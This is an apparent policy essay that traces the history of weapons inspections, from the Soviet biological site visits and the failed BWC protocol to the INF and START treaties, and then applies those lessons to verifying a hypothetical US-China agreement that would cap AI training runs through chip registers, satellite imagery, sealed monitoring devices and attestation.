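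The Soviet Union wanted inspections in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, including three military sites that had once contributed to the offensive programme. The team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. One member, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, later defected to the United States and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived visitors to its own sites.

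In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. That September the three governments formalised the visits. The text of their agreement, on the Federation of American Scientists website, records Russia's assurances that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided trade secrets were protected. The visiting side would normally give 24 hours' notice.

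American and British experts visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994: Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk. At the first three they found signs of biological work from after 1975 that a civilian institute would struggle to explain, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Other organisations of concern shared the locations at Berdsk and Omutninsk, but Russia treated each one legally as a separate site, so the visitors could enter one only by giving up one of their four visits.

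Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose two Pfizer sites in the United States, an American government laboratory for animal diseases, and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool that packaged anthrax vaccine. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Evans Medical had help from British officials and handled its visit without difficulty. Kelly thinks the American visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed anyone's commercial interests. The visits still turned the American drug industry against inspections.

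There were no further visits. The Americans and British most wanted to see Russia's military laboratories, which Russia never opened. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, and Russia offered nothing in return. Russia's presentation that October fell well short of what they had expected. The three governments also disagreed over the definition of a site, the number of visits and access to facilities in other countries. The Russian foreign minister wrote to Washington in April 1996 and received no reply.

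Kelly puts much of the blame on Russian secrecy, but also thinks the three governments lacked the will to continue. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia in the mid-1990s that seemed more likely to succeed.

Reciprocity helped keep order at Votkinsk and in Utah, but in Kelly's view it did more harm in the biological visits, because it distracted attention from Russia and encouraged counter-accusations. At the missile sites, both countries had declared weapons and each was checking the other's. In biology only Russia was under serious suspicion, so equal visits gave it something to bargain with and American companies a reason to object. Kelly concedes that the visits would probably have stopped earlier without reciprocity.

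The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and led Russia to dismantle some equipment at Obolensk, but they never established whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons program.

### The collapse of the protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention were meanwhile trying to give it inspectors. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began work on a legally binding protocol the following year. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, accepted visits to some of them, and submitted to investigations if others accused them of cheating.

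The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and that visits would endanger trade secrets and American biodefence work. John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, repeated these criticisms at a conference in Geneva that November and publicly accused several countries of having biological weapons programmes.

The strongest argument against the protocol was that it would not catch cheats. Kelly, who supported verification, still concluded that no procedure devised so far could show whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. The case for the protocol did not depend on that kind of proof. Declarations and visits would have given governments a baseline to compare with their intelligence, and would have forced a country with a secret programme to tell visitors a consistent story.

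The argument about trade secrets was weaker, since American chemical companies already underwent routine inspections and Evans Medical had coped with its Russian visitors. American chemical manufacturers had supported the chemical weapons treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that have not joined, but Kelly counts the hostility of Pfizer and the drug industry's trade association among the causes of the American rejection.

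*Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that some delegates suspected the United States of wanting to avoid questions about its own secret biodefence projects.

As alternatives, the United States proposed national laws against biological weapons, tighter control of dangerous microbes, and a way for the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspicious outbreaks of disease. The country under investigation would have controlled the area where the investigators worked. The European Union wanted investigators to be able to enter suspicious facilities as well. With less than two hours left in the conference, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The proposal dismayed even close allies, and Tóth adjourned the conference for eleven months.

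The United States was not the only obstacle. Rissanen points out that China, Iran, Pakistan and several others had resisted moving to Tóth's compromise text earlier that year. After the American rejection, they and Russia, which had kept quiet throughout, were among the keenest to resume negotiations. They could support a protocol at little risk by then, because the United States had made sure that there would not be one.

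When the conference resumed in November 2002, governments agreed only to hold annual meetings. Two decades later, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, still discussed the failure to agree on a regime that could create confidence in compliance. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to take up compliance and verification again. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expected that any serious attempt would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals. As of 2026, the working group has not produced a protocol, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

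### Why chemicals were easier

Sarin in a pesticide factory is a violation, or at least needs an urgent explanation, but anthrax in a vaccine laboratory may be part of a vaccine project. Quantities are also less informative in biology, because a small culture can grow into a large one within days. A country can therefore keep the ability to make a biological weapon without stockpiling much of it. Often the only difference between a legal laboratory and an illegal one is what its directors intend to do. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have built a general theory of arms control on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology.

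This difference is only part of the explanation. At Koltsovo the visitors did come across something recognisable, because international agreement allowed only two laboratories to hold smallpox, and Koltsovo was not one of them. The production sites had hardened buildings and space for filling weapons, so they were not easily mistaken for a vaccine business. The visits stopped because Russia would not open its military laboratories and the other two governments would not insist. Chemical inspections also had an easier start, because the United States and Russia had stockpiles they were ready to destroy.

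The chemical ban also raises questions about intent. It allows police to use CS, a tear gas, for riot control but prohibits its use as a method of warfare, and a laboratory test cannot show inspectors which side fired it. The treaty works as well as it does because its negotiators turned a ban on bad purposes into lists and quantities that inspectors can check. An AI treaty that banned only dangerous uses would leave inspectors in roughly the position Kelly was in at Obolensk, having to judge intent without such lists or quantities.

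Lists go out of date, however. Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1 when they were used to poison people in Salisbury, and governments did not agree to add them until November 2019. That was the first change to the lists since the Convention took effect.

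## Why great powers have rarely accepted inspectors

The table below compares the historical cases on the five questions listed at the start. France and Britain count as great powers here from the time they acquired nuclear weapons.

| Case | Great power at the time? | Did it consent? | Did monitoring reach what it competed over? | Likely penalty for cheating | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
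| Germany, 1920–27 | No | No | Yes | Occupation | 7 years, with a long gap |
| Iraq, from 1991 | No | No | Yes | Sanctions, bombing, invasion | 7 years, then 4 months |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Moscow did not | It would have | Punishment without a veto | Never began |
| Euratom in France and Britain | Yes | Yes | No, civil plants only | Court orders, penalties for companies | 47 years in Britain; continues in France |
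| Voluntary offers to the IAEA | Yes | Yes | No, sites the host chose | None in practice | Since 1978 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly, one class of missile | The other side stops complying | 13 years |
| START I and New START | Yes | Yes | Yes, but numbers and not designs | The other side stops complying | 15 years, then 9 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Security Council action, subject to veto | 29 years so far |
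| Biological visits to Russia | Yes | Yes | Partly; military laboratories stayed shut | None | 3 years |

Great powers have agreed to inspections of the weapons at the centre of their rivalry only under the START treaties. In the other cases where inspections began, the host either could not refuse them or kept inspectors away from what mattered most to it.

### The transparency-security trade-off

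The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their arms, so it is odd that they rarely agree to. Coe and Vaynman think this is partly because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

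Their model has two players, a state that might arm and a state that watches it. In each round, the watching state can either take costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offer to settle the dispute. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, accept the offer, and invest secretly in new weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the watching state learns of it immediately. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when monitors are present.

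A deal holds only if the state that might arm does better by complying. Let *δ* be the weight both states give to the next round compared with this one, *S* the extra value the deal creates compared with what follows if it breaks down, and *G* the benefit of having the new weapons compared with suffering the punishment for cheating. The condition is then

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

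The left side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the cheating is detected, and the right side is what the cheater can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying. If satellites and spies make *τ* high enough, the two states can have a "closed" deal without inspectors. If not, they need an "open" deal with inspectors, which also requires that what the inspectors learn not help their government so much that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement. The host can foresee this danger and will refuse access that would reveal that much.

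A deal is therefore possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the host can safely allow. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and find that the main results still hold.

In the model, the two sides could always make a deal if monitors could learn only whether a state was arming, no matter how quickly one of them could build the weapon or how decisive it would be. The watching state would see any cheating immediately and have the same ability to respond as it would without a deal. This seems to contradict Daley's view that a state expecting a decisive and permanent lead has little reason to hold back.

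Much of the disagreement is about what a state loses by restraining itself. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming is pure expense, so a state that gives it up in return for a generous settlement is better off. Advanced AI also earns money and does useful work, and a state that restrained it could lose some of those benefits. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out this kind of loss. The powers of the 1920s, for example, could have made limits on mechanised forces easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries too.

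### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that two rivals each save 10 by holding back. Let *a* be the access each gives the other's inspectors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access. The possibility that the other side is cheating costs each of them 20(1 − *a*), which falls to zero at complete access. Secrets that the inspectors pick up by accident cost each side *La*, where *L* is the damage that complete access would do. The deal is then worth

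10 − 20(1 − *a*) − *La* = (20 − *L*)*a* − 10

to each side, and both want it if the result is above zero.

The deal can work only if *L* is below 10. If *L* is 5, it works once *a* exceeds two thirds. If *L* is 15, it is worth −5 even with complete access, and less with partial access.

The two sides can try to lower *L* by covering equipment that the agreement doesn't concern, or by weighing and X-raying what leaves a factory instead of going inside. If this cuts *L* from 15 to 8, the deal works again for any access above five sixths. They can also leave out the most revealing sites, though this reduces confidence somewhat. Coe and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors at those bases could have helped the United States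 choose targets.

Better satellites can also make a deal worthwhile. If remote observation reduces the harm from possible cheating from 20 to 8, the deal is worth 2 without inspectors, even when *L* is still 15, and admitting them would only make it worse.

Each state in the example worries about both cheating and exposure, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's basic model the watching state worries about cheating and the host worries about exposure. Real access also can't be increased in small, even steps, because a single visit to the wrong room could reveal most of what a host wants to hide.

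### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on them. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. The treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them.

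Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription allowed an army to expand quickly. Limits on aircraft or armies would therefore have needed inspectors, and the Allies knew from their experience in Germany that inspection could work. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

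The British case fits the model imperfectly. In the model, a rival exploits the secrets, but Britain was particularly worried about France, which might stop believing in Britain's Locarno guarantee if it saw how little there was behind it. An international inspectorate that kept a country's secrets from its enemies but not from its friends would not have solved this problem.

Washington and Moscow both recognised the trade-off between verification and security early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also reveal more about the United States. It recommended limiting inspections, although it described them as the only way to assure Soviet compliance. A Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1959 accepted that inspections were necessary but warned that they could harm security.

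The INF Treaty talks are the best evidence for the theory, because the weapons stayed much the same while the two governments changed their estimates of how dangerous inspections would be. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but both sides eventually decided that these would reveal too much. In the second round, American negotiators designed narrower inspections, such as the checks at the factory gate. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. In the illustration's terms, the Soviet figure for *L* had been too high because the people supplying it had their own reasons to exaggerate. American and Chinese AI companies would have a similar incentive if their governments asked them how much harm inspectors could do.

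It is harder to say how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so these cases matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending exposure caused. Officials worried about exposure in nearly every negotiation, but they often had other reasons to refuse inspections. The Baruch Plan would probably have failed anyway, and Russia may have kept inspectors out of its military biological laboratories simply to hide violations.

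### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

How much inspectors see by accident depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and civilian industries use them. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and each inspection is more likely to reveal something unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a commercial drone factory may learn how the country would produce many kinds of military drone in a war.

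| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: limits possible, with restricted access or none |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits possible, with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Technologies can move into or out of this zone. Satellites and orbital weapons had narrow uses in the 1960s but later became widespread and hard to tell apart, and American-Soviet efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed.

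The two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972, and there is more than one explanation for the change. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had also become easier to recognise, because by the 1970s they sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres that looked quite different. Both changes came in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

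Chemical weapons are hard to classify because only specialised military units handle them, but chemical plants are widespread. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones. This would help explain why American law allows routine inspections of chemical companies but lets the President refuse any inspection on national security grounds.

Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their study because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They say that most of the technologies they exclude are widely used, have military and civilian uses that would be hard to tell apart, and are not limited by any international agreement. AI chips look like a clear example. But Vaynman and Volpe do not count the lack of agreements as evidence for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. Governments that came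 to fear advanced AI would have more to gain, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to overcome the difficulty of limiting AI chips.

### Political upheaval as an opening

On 10 September 1987, President Reagan met his advisers in Miami to decide how much verification the INF Treaty needed. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 elections meant for American policy. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that doubts like these probably helped produce the treaty.

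A government has no reason to negotiate if it is sure its rival will cheat, and it can rely on informal understandings if it is sure its rival will behave. New leaders or mass protests in the rival state make both kinds of government less certain. A government that used to trust its rival then hedges by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring. One that used to expect cheating may take a risk on an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. On this account, the two sides can reach an agreement without trusting each other, or even knowing whether the new leader is better than the last one, as long as they are less sure that the other side will cheat.

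Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of interstate wars. Vaynman (2014), the dissertation behind the book, tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes.

Upheaval is still a poor predictor on its own, because governments change far more often than they sign arms agreements. The Soviet Union got new leaders in 1982 and 1984 and accepted no inspectors under either. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so American officials have had no new Chinese leader to make them less sure what to expect. The American presidency has changed hands three times in that period without leading to an inspection agreement. Vaynman's findings are more useful as a reason to have a workable treaty ready, since the opportunity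 may be short and hard to foresee.

### The case that arms control fails when it is needed

Some American strategists think arms control follows peace rather than producing it, because states arm in pursuit of hostile aims that a treaty doesn't change. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must therefore fail between enemies. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a paper for the think tank NIPP, extends his argument to a century of cases.

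Dodge thinks Washington keeps making the same mistakes. It expects negotiations to improve relations, expects others to copy American restraint, and assumes that foreign leaders reason as Americans do. It also follows treaties strictly, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. For example, after signing SALT I and the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, Moscow greatly increased the number and power of its nuclear warheads. The paper's foreword recommends that, if Washington insists on negotiating, it appoint a "red team" to look for these errors.

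The later history of the missile treaties supports part of this argument. When the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, it could do little except complain and eventually leave. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) describes New START as the last arms control agreement with roots in the Cold War negotiations. The treaty's inspections ended for good during the war in Ukraine, when each side had most reason to fear the other.

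The rest of the record is harder for sceptics to explain. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The warheads it added in the 1970s did not violate SALT I, which limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was already putting more warheads on its own missiles. American inspectors kept visiting Russian nuclear bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the visits first stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

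Gray was probably right that relations usually have to improve somewhat before rivals accept inspectors. The INF Treaty followed a change in Soviet policy and did not cause it. But Reagan's advisers were still arguing about Soviet intentions three months before the signing, so the rivalry had not ended. The inspections also outlasted the good relations that had made them possible. It is also hard to test the claim that arms control fails when it is needed, because a successful agreement tends to make the danger look smaller afterwards, which lets sceptics say the agreement was never needed.

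*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 cases since the First World War, gives the sceptics some further support. It finds that limits on national forces are more likely to fail between rival great powers. Agreements between such rivals are also more likely to fail without delegation, and the study suggests that delegation may help when great powers are involved. The sample is small and covers only conventional forces, but the results suggest that an agreement's design can matter even when relations are bad.

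### How long inspectors took to arrive

An agreement on AI would have to come quickly, and the historical delays are discouraging. The table below shows the time from a weapon's first large-scale use in war to the next international agreement or agency dealing with it, and then to the first inspection of a great power's weapons or suspected weapons sites. It leaves out bans imposed on a defeated country.

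| Weapon | First large-scale use | Next agreement or agency | Delay | First inspection of a great power | Delay from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 82 years |
| Biological weapons | 1940 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 32 years | Visits to Soviet institutes, 1991 | 51 years |
| Ballistic missiles | 1944 | SALT I, 1972 | 28 years | INF Treaty, 1988 | 44 years |
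| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 12 years | INF Treaty, 1988 | 43 years |

These dates depend on which events one counts. The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, and a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had already banned gas shells. The Protocol also covered biological weapons, fifteen years before Japan used them in China. For nuclear weapons, one could start with the United Nations commission of 1946, which negotiated for years without bringing anything under control. Euratom inspected French civil plants long before any inspector entered an American or Soviet missile base.

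All the first inspections took place between 1988 and 1997, so the delays mostly show how long each weapon had existed when the Cold War ended. They are not four separate measurements of how long it takes to develop an inspection system. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) dates the first American-Soviet agreements limiting strategic offensive weapons to the early 1970s, when the two governments could rely on satellites for monitoring. The governments took about sixteen more years to let inspectors in.

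Inspectors began work less than seven months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, helped by knowing what they were looking for. Even so, political disagreement had taken up most of the 43 years since Hiroshima, so an AI agreement could come much sooner if the politics changed sooner.

### Has any great power accepted intrusive monitoring?

Great powers have accepted intrusive monitoring under the missile treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They admitted inspectors to important sites under START I.

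No great power has let inspectors confirm that it had completely given up a weapon it still considered vital. Washington and Moscow have completely given up some weapons under inspection, but only ones they could spare.

Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain this. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a rival that still has a hundred of its own. A treaty that capped AI development at a high level would therefore be closer to what great powers have accepted before than a ban on superintelligence, under which a single secret project might overturn the balance of power.

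## Inspecting AI: a limit on training runs as a worked case

Daley's hypothetical agreement on training runs is a useful test of how much of this experience carries over to AI. It would oblige the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size in advance and to let monitors follow it. Each country could still train models of any size, as long as the other had notice. As Daley describes it, national laws would make AI laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large groups of chips keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare selected records with lists of chips, and could ask for managed access if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand which breaches were serious and what the consequences would be.

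Unlike the START treaties, which made both sides limit their weapons, this agreement would make them give up only the ability to surprise each other. But the inspectors' job would hardly be easier, because they would still have to determine the size of every large training run, often on private companies' computers that also do ordinary commercial work.

### The arithmetic

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

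operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and estimate the running time from electricity use. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on how well the engineers have organised the work. At 50% utilisation, the same site would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so a cautious inspector would calculate the most operations it could have performed.

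Daley does not say how large a run must be for the agreement to cover it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban runs above a numerical limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty technical methods. The choice of limit makes a big difference to the inspectors. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit, using the same chips and utilisation. The power figures assume about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, requires.

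| Chips | Power | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Suppose the two countries choose 10²⁶. Inspectors could then ignore a single site with 1,000 chips, but at 10²⁴ they could not.

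The inspectors would have to check that operators have described their declared runs accurately, that known data centres are not doing undeclared large runs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. Take a site with 100,000 chips that declares no large run. It could have performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the inspectors need to know what the chips did. If they can confirm that 68% of the chip time went on other work, the rest is too little for a run of 10²⁶ operations. With a limit of 10²⁵, they would have to confirm about 97%.

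### From outside: satellites, electricity and chip counts

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In one test that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, software for sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites have the same sort of cooling equipment as hospitals and offices.

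Electricity records can help, because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody has published an error rate for this method.

Satellite monitoring reveals little beyond what a rival's intelligence agencies would collect anyway, and it works today for large sites that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state is trying to conceal them. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but one with 100,000 would need only a month.

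Following chips from the factory is easier than looking for them later. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres. Tracking chips this way would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

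Chips already sold are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each. The Control Commission in Germany had the same difficulty when it counted surrendered rifles without knowing how many there had been. But the uncertainty about AI chips should matter less over time if every new chip goes on the register and the old ones become a small share of the total.

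A chip register shows how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not what the chips are used for. A government may be as reluctant to disclose this information as the Soviet Union was to disclose its uranium. Ansari thinks a register needs engineering work but no basic research.

### Inside the data centre

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras to make sure no chips leave. In its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, compares these visits to START inspections. It thinks they could begin almost immediately.

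The visits would establish a site's computing capacity, but not how it was being used. A chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. At Votkinsk, by contrast, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by the length of its second stage.

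Inspectors could get around part of this problem by checking the cables. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions can send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and existing technology would need only minor modifications.

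This method works only as long as training needs fast connections. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run spread across distant sites had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. But developers are getting better at spreading out training, and Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that doing so will soon reduce a run's efficiency very little. Slow connections would be a good safeguard for the first few years of an agreement, but relying on them for longer would be unwise.

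Visits also expose more than a register does. Inspectors might learn how an AI company connects its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do work for the military or the intelligence services. As a last resort, they could confirm that a data centre is switched off, which reveals very little but means the owner loses the use of the site.

### Sealed monitoring devices

Inspectors could learn what chips are doing, without reading everything on them, by attaching devices that both countries have examined and sealed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds, network taps that copy the data passing between chips and analog sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. Secure computers would compare these recordings with the work the operator declared and report only whether they matched.

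Taps can provide strong evidence because they copy the work, but the copies could contain the model or its training data, so a leak from a tap would harm the host more than a careless visitor would. Power readings reveal less and are easier to misread. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they were tested in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

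*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another design, which would put the device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would watch one exit instead of the whole site, as the Americans did at the Votkinsk gate. The design is still only schematic.

Engineers have begun testing some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and the tests cover a few racks, far short of 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design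 and test a retrofit device for existing chips in less than two years. That estimate now looks optimistic, though few people have been working on the problem.

### Attestation by the chips

Some chips can produce signed reports about their own software, a process called attestation. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. The chip checks its basic software when it starts, then signs a report that an outsider can verify. A more advanced version could prove that a data centre ran only approved code, without showing anyone the model.

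Attestation can also help locate a chip. A server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

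In principle, attestation gives a lot of assurance and exposes very little. But it only works if both countries trust the chips. Someone who extracted the secret key could forge the reports, and China would have to trust security features that an American company had designed. Ansari also finds that existing technology does not cover the thousands of chips that work together in a large run. Chips that could securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to come into wide use.

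Lawfare gives a more optimistic assessment, that verification with confidential computing, the technology behind these signed reports, could be used at scale today. It reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have piloted the approach. Use at scale is plausible for a company that wants to show an outsider that it is behaving well. But in an agreement between rivals, the technology would have to withstand a government that had the chips and could spend years trying to break them.

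### Re-running part of the work

If a company declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors can check the claim by repeating a small part of the run. During training, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy on other computers, and see whether the result matches the next copy. The match may not be exact, because chips do not always give identical results for the same calculation.

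The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training run. If 5% of the intervals in a record were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time. Inspectors at Votkinsk used the same principle when they opened eight missile canisters a year.

Re-running can show that the declared run took place as described, but not that there was no other run. To rule out other runs, inspectors need to know that the declared work accounts for enough of the chip time. The method also requires the company to put its model, data and code on computers it does not control. Both countries would have to trust those computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The usual suggestion is a small, jointly guarded data centre. Nobody has built one, and Ansari thinks re-running itself still needs research.

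### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could also question the engineers, or offer protection and rewards to anyone who reports a secret run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes these methods as relatively simple, with plenty of precedents, and they could start before any of the new hardware was ready. They can also reveal things that instruments aren't designed to detect. For example, American and British leaders confronted Moscow over its biological weapons programme only after Pasechnik defected.

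That was sixteen years after the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, whereas a training run might last only 90 days. The method also depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small site employs fewer people, and if AI did more of the research, even fewer would need to know.

Interviews could be the most revealing method. An engineer who can confirm that a run stayed under the limit can also explain how the company trains its models. Interviewers would therefore have to keep to agreed questions, probably with someone from the host country present, and these restrictions would make witnesses less candid.

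### What could start now

If the agreement took effect tomorrow, inspectors could count the chips at large declared sites, watch for new sites by satellite and interview staff. They could show that many sites were too small for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. To determine what a large site had done with its chips, they would also need to read its records and code, as in the AI Frontiers proposal for whole-lab inspection.

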